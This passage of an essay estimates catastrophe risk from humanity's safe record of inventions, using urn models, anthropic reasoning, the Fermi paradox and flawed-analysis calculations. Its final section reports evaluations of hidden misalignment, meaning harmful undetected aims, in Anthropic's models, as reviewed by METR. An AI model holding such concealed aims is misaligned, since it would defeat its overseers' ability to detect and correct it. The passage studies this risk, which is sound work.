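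Their method can exclude little when the record is short, as its application to nuclear weapons shows. People lived with these weapons for 81 years, from 1945 to 2026, without going extinct. If the extinction rate were about 2.8 percent per year, surviving that long would have a 10 percent likelihood, and at 17 percent per year the likelihood would be one in a million. One year of survival with a new technology rules out almost nothing.

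## How the answer changes if there are many civilizations

A single civilization would have to be very lucky to make 500 safe draws from an urn in which 1 percent of the balls are black. But if a million civilizations have urns like that, some of them will almost certainly be that lucky. The survivors then have to decide whether their survival is evidence about the urn, given that some civilization was almost certain to survive anyway.

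Suppose a million civilizations exist and the laws of nature give them all the same kind of urn. Either none of the balls are black or 1 percent are, with equal prior probabilities, and a black ball kills everyone in the civilization that draws it. After each civilization has made 500 draws, as ours has, all million remain if the urns are safe, and about 6,600 remain if they are dangerous.

If there are many civilizations, it is practically certain that at least one will make 500 safe draws with either kind of urn, so learning that one has would be almost no evidence about which kind it is. Learning that a particular civilization, picked beforehand, has made 500 safe draws would favor safe urns by about 152 to 1, the same as if there were only one civilization. It is not obvious which of these is closer to learning that we have survived.

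The puzzle arises only because all the civilizations share one kind of urn. If half had safe urns and half had dangerous ones, about 500,000 civilizations with safe urns and 3,300 with dangerous ones would reach draw 500. The odds that our urn is safe would then again be 152 to 1.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the actual observers in some reference class, the group they count themselves in. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they should favor each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in their own situation that it predicts. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each civilization have one observer per draw.

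The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis by its number of observers. At draw 500 there are 1,000,000 observers if the urns are safe and about 6,600 if they are dangerous, so SIA favors safe urns by 152 to 1, the same ratio that ordinary updating gives for a single civilization.

The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class contains only observers at draw 500, all of them see a safe record with either kind of urn, so the record is no evidence about which kind it is. Defenders of the anthropic shadow need to assume this reference class.

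If the class contains observers at every draw, the answer depends on the fraction of them who are at draw 500. With dangerous urns, there are about 99 million observers in all, and about one in 15,000 is at draw 500. With safe urns, the fraction depends on how many draws each civilization makes in total. If each makes 1,000, the fraction is one in 1,000, which favors safe urns by 15 to 1. If each makes 100,000, the fraction is one in 100,000, which favors dangerous urns by 6.6 to 1.

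| Rule | Which urns the record favors | Probability of dangerous urns |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | Safe, by 152 to 1 | 0.65% |
| SSA, observers at draw 500 only | Neither | 50% |
| SSA, all draws, 1,000 per safe civilization | Safe, by 15 to 1 | 6.2% |
| SSA, all draws, 100,000 per safe civilization | Dangerous, by 6.6 to 1 | 87% |

A dangerous urn would almost certainly produce a black ball within the next 500 draws, so the last column is also roughly the risk over that period.

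### The doomsday argument

The last row is an example of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie popularized. Safe urns produce 152 times as many observers at draw 500 as dangerous ones, but if safe civilizations make 100,000 draws, they produce about 1,010 times as many observers in total. Someone at draw 500 would then be very early, which is less surprising if no civilization gets very far. The two effects balance when a safe civilization makes about 15,000 draws.

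The usual version counts people instead of draws. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021) gives an example in which humanity is equally likely to end after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, you were a million times more likely to be the 70 billionth if humanity ends early, so you should be almost certain that it will.

SIA cancels this argument. In the million-civilization example, SIA first favors safe urns by 1,010 to 1, because they produce more observers. Learning that we are at draw 500 then favors dangerous urns by 6.6 to 1. Together, these favor safe urns by 152 to 1, however long the future is.

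*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) argues that the doomsday argument survives SIA once we allow for uncertainty about the number of civilizations. If *n* people have been born so far, Simpson's formula gives a probability of *m*/(*n* + *m*) that humanity ends within the next *m* births. With 100 billion births so far and 140 million a year from now on, humanity has an even chance of lasting about another 700 years. Simpson puts the risk at about 0.2 percent a year. For large counts, the formula is the same as Laplace's rule with births as draws, so it also depends on a prior and a clock.

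His result depends on assuming that the total number of observers does not depend on how long civilizations last. In the example, a million safe civilizations with 100,000 draws each have 100 billion observers. If urns were dangerous, it would take about a billion civilizations to produce as many. About 6.6 million of them would reach draw 500, compared with one million safe ones, so even SIA would favor danger by 6.6 to 1. But it is hard to see why dangerous technology would mean a thousand times as many civilizations. It seems more natural to assume that the number of civilizations that arise does not depend on what happens to them later.

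### Matching the known chances

Thomas's case against the anthropic shadow also depends on how people should reason about their place among observers. His paper on the shadow discusses this using the example of a person who has forgotten who he is. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 100, and Jacob exists in both. If Jacob gives each world a probability of one-half before he knows who he is, his chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning his name favors the small world by 10 to 1. He can match the coin's even odds before he learns who he is or afterward, but not both.

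The doomsday argument matches credences to the chances before people learn who they are, whereas Thomas matches them afterward, because people normally know who they are when they reason about coins and volcanoes. He is willing to accept strange results for someone with total amnesia. Adding the self-indication assumption (SIA) or changing the reference class could make credences match the chances at both times, but Thomas thinks people should be able to reason about ordinary chances without first doing either.

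His 2021 paper generalizes this. When the chances are known, the probability that I am in one situation, given that I am in some broader one, is usually the expected number of observers in the first divided by the expected number in the second. If a single fair coin had chosen the urns for all million civilizations, the expected number of civilizations at draw 500 would be about 503,300, with 500,000 of them from the case where the urns are safe. The probability of safe urns is therefore 99.35 percent, or 152 to 1, as under SIA.

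Thomas reaches this result without treating "I exist" as evidence. Some defenders of SIA imagine that actual people are drawn at random from a stock of possible people, so a larger population gives each possible person a better chance of existing. Thomas doubts this picture, partly because I may be able to know that I exist without any evidence, in which case learning it could not change any probabilities. His rule also does not require a reference class. However, it applies directly only when the hypotheses have known chances, and hypotheses about the laws of nature do not.

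### Objections to each rule

The choice of reference class is the most obvious difficulty for SSA. In the example, the probability of dangerous urns moves from 50 percent to either 6 or 87 percent, depending on the class. These conflicting answers to the same question are a problem for Simpson's view that having several classes is harmless. Simpson's reason is that each class gives a reasonable estimate of its own size, as long as nobody picks a class by looking for a recent landmark such as the invention of nuclear weapons.

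Including future observers also makes the evidence depend on how many draws the civilizations plan to make. If all million civilizations intend to make 100,000 draws if they can, and then all decide to stop at 1,000, the probability under SSA that their urns are dangerous falls from 87 to 6 percent, although nobody has learned anything about the urns.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a defense of SIA, uses one of Bostrom's stories to make a similar objection. Adam and Eve are the first two people, and if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, Adam should expect the deer, because otherwise he would be one of the first two people among billions. Bostrom accepts that this expectation is justified but denies that Adam has any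 power over deer. Ćirković replies that such situations are very unlikely to arise. The defense of SIA seems right that neither reply makes the expectation reasonable.

Leaving future people out of the reference class would avoid these results, but the paper argues that this ignores ordinary evidence. If Adam learns that he is the first person, he should become less confident that there will be billions of people, since with billions he would probably have been someone else. Anyone who excludes future people has to explain why Adam should not update in this way.

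SIA has its own well-known problem, which Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. The defense of SIA is that the reasoning is correct, but that nobody should be certain enough of SIA to ignore an experiment, and that SSA can be just as presumptuous. For example, a follower of SSA would have to reject good archaeological evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans, because people alive today would then be surprisingly late among all humans.

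For the urns, this means that SIA favors whichever hypothesis puts more civilizations at draw 500, whether or not it is the safer one. The figure of 152 to 1 assumes a million civilizations in both cases. If the dangerous universe had more than 152 times as many civilizations as the safe one, SIA would favor the dangerous hypothesis instead.

Simpson objects that SIA chooses its evidence after the event. If all you know about a lottery is that six particular numbers once came up, you can't conclude that there have been many drawings, because you could have used any other six numbers in the same way. If you had written those numbers down beforehand, their coming up would be evidence of many drawings. The defense of SIA uses nearly the same test. If you think of one possible blueberry at random and then find that it exists, you have evidence that there are many blueberries. The two sides agree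 about both examples but disagree about whether your existence is more like a number written down beforehand or one read off afterward.

The disagreement may be partly about goals. Suppose a planner must either tell every civilization that reaches draw 500 to stop inventing or tell them all to go on. Stopping saves about 6,500 civilizations if the urns are dangerous, but deprives a million civilizations of their future inventions if the urns are safe. A planner who adds up civilizations will give the two cases the same relative weight as they have under SIA, while one who cares only about the proportion of survivors that do well will give the two cases equal weight, as if the record were no evidence.

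If the number of civilizations is fixed, 152 to 1 seems the best answer. It matches the answer we would give for any civilization picked beforehand, and it does not change with people's plans. It is much less secure if the number of civilizations is uncertain.

### The silent sky as a record of other draws

Other civilizations could also provide more direct evidence. If the laws of nature fix the colors of the balls, then civilizations elsewhere may have already made the draws that lie ahead of us. Nobody has found any sign of them. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues "Where are they?" in 1950. One possible solution is that every other civilization drew a black ball. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, thinks the correct solution is certain to tell us something about humanity's future.

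This requires other urns to resemble ours, which is doubtful if, as Nielsen argues, danger depends on circumstances as well as physics. For example, a fire would destroy his imaginary planet of magnesium sand but not Earth.

#### Sotos's model

Biotechnology may be an exception. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, argues that any intelligent species produced by evolution will have something like genes, and therefore something like genetic diseases, which it will want to cure. The ability to cure a genetic disease brings the ability to cause one. He also expects civilizations to reach this point while they still live crowded together on one planet.

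His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that civilization lasts *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

The median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how large *E* could become with biotechnology, he searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers had about 1.6 million named authors, and about 180,000 of them had written five or more.

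If *E* reached a million and *P* were only one in a billion, a civilization would have a median of about 700 years left. After 56,000 years, which is 80 times as long, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would still exist. The visible universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so Sotos concludes that biotechnology alone could explain why we haven't detected other civilizations.

Nobody has measured *P*, and the results depend heavily on it. With *E* at 180,000, a *P* of one in 10 million gives a median of 39 years, while one in a billion gives 3,900. *E* is also a guess about the future, since Sotos says far fewer people engineer artificial organisms today.

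The figure of one in 10²⁴ also requires the danger to stay the same for 56,000 years. Sotos thinks this is unlikely for any real civilization, though he argues that new methods of attack might keep appearing as people learn to stop the old ones. If a civilization with the same *E* and *P* became safe after 1,000 years, through better defenses or by settling other planets, its chance of surviving would be 37 percent.

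The model also gives every civilization the same *E* and *P*. Letting *P* vary between civilizations around the same average would lengthen lifetimes. If 1 percent of civilizations found a way to reduce the danger to zero, 1 percent would survive indefinitely, instead of one in 10²⁴. Sotos says that letting *P* vary around the same average would shorten lifetimes, but that is true only of differences among the people in one civilization.

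If *B* new civilizations appear each year, the model implies that fewer than *B*/(*EP*) exist at any time. Sotos suggests that searches for extraterrestrial life could put an upper limit on *EP* by showing that there are no more than a certain number of civilizations. But under his inequality, an upper limit on *EP* requires showing that there are at least a certain number. Finding few civilizations wouldn't show whether *EP* is high or low, because something else could be keeping the number down.

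#### Other explanations of the silence

Astronomers may have found no other civilizations partly because they have searched so little of the sky. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) calls the searches so far "woefully incomplete" and says that modern surveys cover about 1,000 to 10,000 targets. The Milky Way has roughly 300 billion stars. If a million of them had civilizations that a survey could detect, a survey of 10,000 random stars would have a 3 percent chance of finding one. With 6,600 civilizations, the chance would be 0.02 percent. Finding nothing is therefore almost equally likely whether the urn is safe or dangerous.

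Silence is better evidence if surviving civilizations spread, because a single one could then fill the galaxy. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers self-copying spacecraft and finds three broad explanations for their absence: other civilizations might not exist, might be watching us unseen, or might all be short-lived. The last explanation works only if there are no exceptions. In the million-civilization example, each civilization would have to make almost 1,400 draws from an urn with 1 percent black balls before the expected number of survivors fell below one.

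Simpson thinks that even with such spacecraft, silence would be uninformative. If the spacecraft had stripped Earth of its resources, we would never have evolved, so all observers find their own planet untouched. But we can also look elsewhere, and a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none where a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

The main rival explanation for the silence is that life is rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence seems paradoxical only because people multiply best guesses and ignore how uncertain each one is. In their illustration, the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars has an expected 100 civilizations and almost no chance of being empty.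 If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

With more realistic uncertainties, they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before considering the silence. Taking the silence into account raised this to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on which observations they used. It greatly lowered their estimate of how often life begins, but lowered their estimate of a civilization's typical lifetime by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. This would change if scientists could narrow their estimates for the early steps, such as the origin of life, to within seven orders of magnitude.

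#### Combining silence with survival

The next table adds the possibility that life is rare to the example. Suppose there are either a million civilizations or only ours, and all four combinations have equal priors. Suppose also that any other civilizations started long before ours, and that a civilization that reaches draw 2,000 spreads so widely that we would notice it.

| Case | Chance of a silent sky | Expected number of civilizations reaching draw 500 |
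|---|---|---|
| A million civilizations, safe urns | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| A million civilizations, dangerous urns | 99.8% | 6,600 |
| Only ours, safe urn | 100% | 1 |
| Only ours, dangerous urn | 100% | 0.0066 |

Silence rules out the first case. Leaving aside our own survival, this raises the probability of dangerous urns from 50 to 67 percent. If the prior probability of rare life were 90 percent instead of 50, the probability of dangerous urns would rise only to about 53 percent. Ordinary updating on our civilization's own 500 safe draws has a much larger effect. With equal priors, it lowers the probability from 67 percent to about 1.3 percent.

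SIA gives almost the opposite answer. Once silence has ruled out the first case, nearly all the remaining observers at draw 500 are in the second, so SIA favors dangerous urns by about 6,600 to 1. This is Katja Grace's 2010 argument that SIA favors a galaxy full of civilizations at our stage, and that if none ever becomes visible, something must usually stop them later.

One defense of SIA is that it also favors an infinite universe, which would contain infinitely many people whether the danger came early or late. But if this defense works, it also removes the 152 to 1 ratio in favor of safety, because infinitely many civilizations would reach draw 500 with either kind of urn.

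*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which some civilizations expand from galaxy to galaxy. Let *q* be the chance that a civilization at our stage eventually does so. Applying SIA means dividing the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Someone who initially thought *q* was equally likely to be 50 percent or 1 percent would become 98 percent confident that it is 1 percent. Low values gain probability because, if most civilizations expanded, they would already have filled much of space, leaving less room for young ones like ours.

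This applies to every independent danger that all civilizations must face before they expand, including black balls. A survey that found no expanding civilizations would not change the result. Our own past survival would not help much either, because Olson and Ord's estimate of how often civilizations reach our stage spans many orders of magnitude, and a higher birth rate of civilizations could offset heavy early losses.

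The same reasoning also predicts that the fastest practical spacecraft will be surprisingly slow, since slow expansion leaves more room for new civilizations to arise. Olson and Ord treat this prediction as a test. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, either SIA or their model of the universe is probably wrong, and the pessimistic estimate of *q* loses its support.

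## Judging one invention rather than the whole urn

A government deciding whether to fund a new method of enriching uranium needs to know how dangerous that method is. The safe record gives only the average danger of all inventions, which is of little use here because it is the same for the uranium method as for a better zipper. Anyone who knows something specific about an invention should use that knowledge as well as the average.

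### Textures

In the plain urn, nobody can judge an invention before drawing it, because the color of every ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that the balls also have textures, which correlate with color and which people can feel before pulling a ball out. He needs textures to make sense of differential technological development, the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because following it requires some way of telling in advance which are which.

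It is fairly obvious whether some inventions are likely to do harm. Enriching uranium with lasers could make bomb fuel cheaper and allow smaller plants, and Bostrom thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks is mostly protective. He also thinks the risk of an accident is higher when a technology creates conditions that have never existed before. Bostrom answers the objection that somebody else will make a dangerous invention anyway by saying that if a scientist's work made no difference to when the invention arrived, it would be a waste of money. Even a month's delay could matter if the danger lasts until someone develops a defense.

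How much a ball's texture should change people's minds depends on how reliable the texture is and on the base rate, which is the share of all balls that are black. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, or 100 black balls in 100,000, and experts have two tests for danger.

| | Accurate test | Crude test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of black balls it flags | 99% | 90% |
| Share of safe balls it flags | 0.01% | 10% |
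| Black balls flagged, out of 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Safe balls flagged, out of 99,900 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged ball is black | 91% | 0.9% |
| Chance that an unflagged ball is black | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

A flag from the accurate test outweighs the base rate, because that test flags 99 black balls and only ten safe ones. The crude test flags nearly as many black balls but also 9,990 safe ones, so a ball it flags is still more than 99 percent likely to be safe.

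The prior odds that a ball is black are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is 9,900 for the accurate test and 9 for the crude one. A flagged ball is more likely to be black than safe only if the ratio is above 999, so the test must flag fewer than about one safe ball in 1,000, even if it catches every black one.

A crude test can still matter for a decision. If the test flags an invention, the estimated chance that it is a black ball rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, and few inventions would be worth a 0.9 percent chance of destroying civilization.

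The accuracy of a real texture is hard to measure. Historians could estimate its rate of false alarms from past inventions that looked threatening and turned out to be safe. But nobody has examined a black ball, so nobody can measure how often the texture would identify one.

Freitas-Groff's test for danger flagged 81 inventions, none of which caused extinction. For a false alarm rate below one in 1,000, he would have had to start from a list of more than 80,000 inventions, far more than any timeline of famous ones contains, so his test is crude. But the 81 safe outcomes still give an estimate of about 0.6 percent for the chance that the next invention it flags will cause extinction. A crude test may be most useful for picking out the relevant part of the record of safe inventions.

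### A map of the urn

Ćirković would go further with his map of possible technologies, described earlier. He wants people to look inside the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. The map would show technologies that could stabilize civilization as well as the dangerous branches, and governments could use it to discourage the most dangerous research. Bostrom turns to surveillance and policing to deal with whatever comes out of the urn, but Ćirković argues that steering invention itself would make more sense.

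Ćirković's main analogy is a broken-down car. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, and a repair can look hopeless to its owner. A good mechanic can fix it without knowing every part in detail, because they have a mental map of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković thinks a map of technology could work the same way.

Efforts to judge a single invention can build on some existing methods. In exploratory engineering, researchers work out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly be developed one day. Forecasters already use patent analysis, simulations and structured expert surveys, and a 2021 study of the aerospace industry ranked such methods against several criteria. Ćirković takes his ideal from a novel by Karl Schroeder, in which a character can look up any invention in a database and see all the others it requires. He admits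 that the real world is far from having anything like this.

Besides the objection that the tree is too complex to map, Ćirković considers the possibility that the worst threats would do their harm through society. For example, a much more advanced form of today's deepfakes might distort public debate everywhere. Such effects would be even harder to model than those of a bomb.

Ćirković replies that engineers have often done what experts called impossible. He cites the philosopher Auguste Comte, who said that people would never learn the chemical composition of distant stars; Orville Wright, who said that no flying machine would fly from New York to Paris; and John von Neumann, who concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the skeptic, but concedes that these examples don't show the problem can be solved.

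These examples seem to support his critics at least as much. Wright and von Neumann were leading experts on their own inventions, yet they failed to foresee what those inventions would become within a few decades. Anyone drawing the map would have to make the same kind of prediction. The list is also selective, because it includes only claims of impossibility that failed and omits those that have held up, such as the claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible.

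Unlike a mapmaker, the mechanic works on a car that already exists, and other mechanics have seen thousands like it fail. A black ball may depend on science that nobody knows yet. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the American military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen thinks the mistake was understandable. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. To someone who doesn't know a good deal of new physics, it seems absurd that this could destroy a city.

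So the objection about complexity succeeds only against a complete map, and a partial one could still greatly reduce the risk. Suppose one ball in 1,000 is black and a map locates 80 percent of the black balls. If everybody leaves those alone, about one in 5,000 of the remaining balls is black, and the risk of drawing a black ball in the next thousand draws falls from 63 to 18 percent.

They might not, and a map of black balls would help anyone looking for one. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information, and that it lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. Nielsen describes a small real case. The physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out a design for a crude nuclear bomb after reading the Ted Taylor interview mentioned earlier, which did not explain how to make one. Knowing that a simple design existed was apparently a large part of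 the help he needed. Publishing the dangerous branches of the map would give everyone the same kind of hint, and keeping them secret would lead back to Szilard's dilemma in the easy-nukes story.

### When the safety analysis may be wrong

If experts inspect an invention closely and find it safe, the base rate might seem to have no further use. But the experts could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

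P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe also has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues chose theirs only as an illustration. If the argument turns out to be worthless, people know only what kind of invention they have, so the natural estimate is the urn's base rate for that kind.

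Counting balls gives the same answer. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a million inventions include a thousand black balls. If one analysis in 1,000 is flawed, and a flawed analysis always gives the result "safe," one of those thousand will pass. Almost a million safe balls will also pass, so an invention that has passed has about a one-in-a-million chance of being black.

The calculation assumes that flaws are equally common in analyses of safe and black balls. This may be optimistic because the most dangerous inventions could involve the least understood science. If the overall rate of flaws stayed at 1 in 1,000 but analyses of black balls were ten times as likely to be flawed, the risk would rise to about 1 in 100,000.

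The next table uses several base rates from earlier sections, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the same report of a one-in-a-billion risk.

| Source of the base rate | Risk if the analysis is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safe draws, log-uniform prior with 10% on a clean urn | 0.0064% | 1 in 15 million |
| 1,000 safe draws, Laplace's rule | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| Threatening inventions (Freitas-Groff) | 0.61% | 1 in 160,000 |
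| A new category of threatening invention (Freitas-Groff) | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |

The last two rows are probably more relevant than the others, because people seldom commission a safety analysis for an invention that worries nobody.

The report's own figure hardly affects the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from a particle collider would cause a disaster. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change any entry in the table's last column.

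The base rate matters little when an inspection finds real danger. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project physicists had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation was flawed, and Laplace's base rate applied in that case, the overall risk would be 0.9991 percent, so the safe record would make no practical difference. The record does matter when the analysis finds a very low risk.

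#### How often analyses are flawed

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

They divide an argument into its theory *T*, its model *M* and its calculations *C*. If errors in calculation are independent of the rest, the chance that all three are adequate is

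P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of the time left out radioactivity, which heats the planet. The Castle Bravo miscalculation came from a faulty model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If the theory, model and calculations each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being inadequate, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3 percent, and the one-in-a-million risk would triple.

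Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. An influential analysis of whether a collider at Brookhaven could turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact, put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would again be 0.3 percent. In a 1946 report that Bostrom quotes, the physicists who studied ignition of the atmosphere found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

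A safety claim is much more reliable when it rests on several independent arguments than on one. A 2008 analysis gave three arguments that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider near Geneva, would be harmless. First, they should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have done harm. If that was wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

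If each argument had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail in one case in a billion. But they all rely on physics, so a single mistake could make them all fail. If the chance of such a mistake were 1 in 100,000, multiplying it by Laplace's base rate would give a risk of about 1 in 100 million.

The argument from stars also relies on a safe record, though one made by nature instead of inventors. Such records are useful when nature has repeated the same experiment many times, but Nielsen explains why they are less useful for deliberate designs. There are so many ways to arrange water molecules that billions of years of chance have tried only a minute fraction of them. The fact that ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches, has never formed by chance therefore doesn't show that it is impossible, though people sometimes argue that it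 does. Someone who understood water well could search directly for a dangerous arrangement.

#### Using the base rate in a decision

Ord and colleagues also calculated when the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would be acceptable. They supposed that society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, defined as the world population, then 6.5 billion, multiplied by the probability of destroying the Earth. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

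The safe record provides an argument but doesn't settle whether the collider passes, because that depends on the prior and on which inventions the collider is grouped with. Under the log-uniform prior, the base rate of 0.0064 percent gives about 40 expected deaths. Laplace's 0.1 percent gives 650, which is also within the limit, but Freitas-Groff's 0.61 percent gives about 4,000, which exceeds it. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that was almost certain at any of these risk levels.

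One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. The base rate is also reassuring, because people have dropped a vast number of pencils without destroying the world.

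Their argument could also be flawed, as they acknowledge. But suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the original figure of one in a billion is right and a 10 percent chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is then about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the original.

### Artificial intelligence

Freitas-Groff's 0.61 percent comes from applying the safe record directly to artificial intelligence (AI). Nielsen is more concerned with people who assume safety without arguing for it. He calls their assumption the Friendly World Hypothesis, which is roughly that people are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He implicitly believed it for most of his life. He writes that it made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the science of the last hundred years is a reason to consider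 that it may be wrong. He thinks disputes about the risk from AI often depend on this hypothesis, and as of 2023 he had not read a good case for low risk from anyone who believed it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI to those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Neither group had large statistical trials. The paper argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to use experts' rough probabilities, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, the safe record can do little to lower them. Suppose experts put the risk at 10 percent and there is an even chance that their reasoning is worthless. The overall risk is still about 5.3 percent with Freitas-Groff's base rate as the fallback, and 5 percent with a base rate of zero.

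Evaluators of existing AI systems rely more on inspection. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does argue partly from a track record in its *Risk Report* (2026). It says experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (harmful aims that nobody has detected) unlikely in newer ones. But it lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

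That judgment is about what particular models could do, and it would not apply to much more capable ones, however many earlier models had been safe. A second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.
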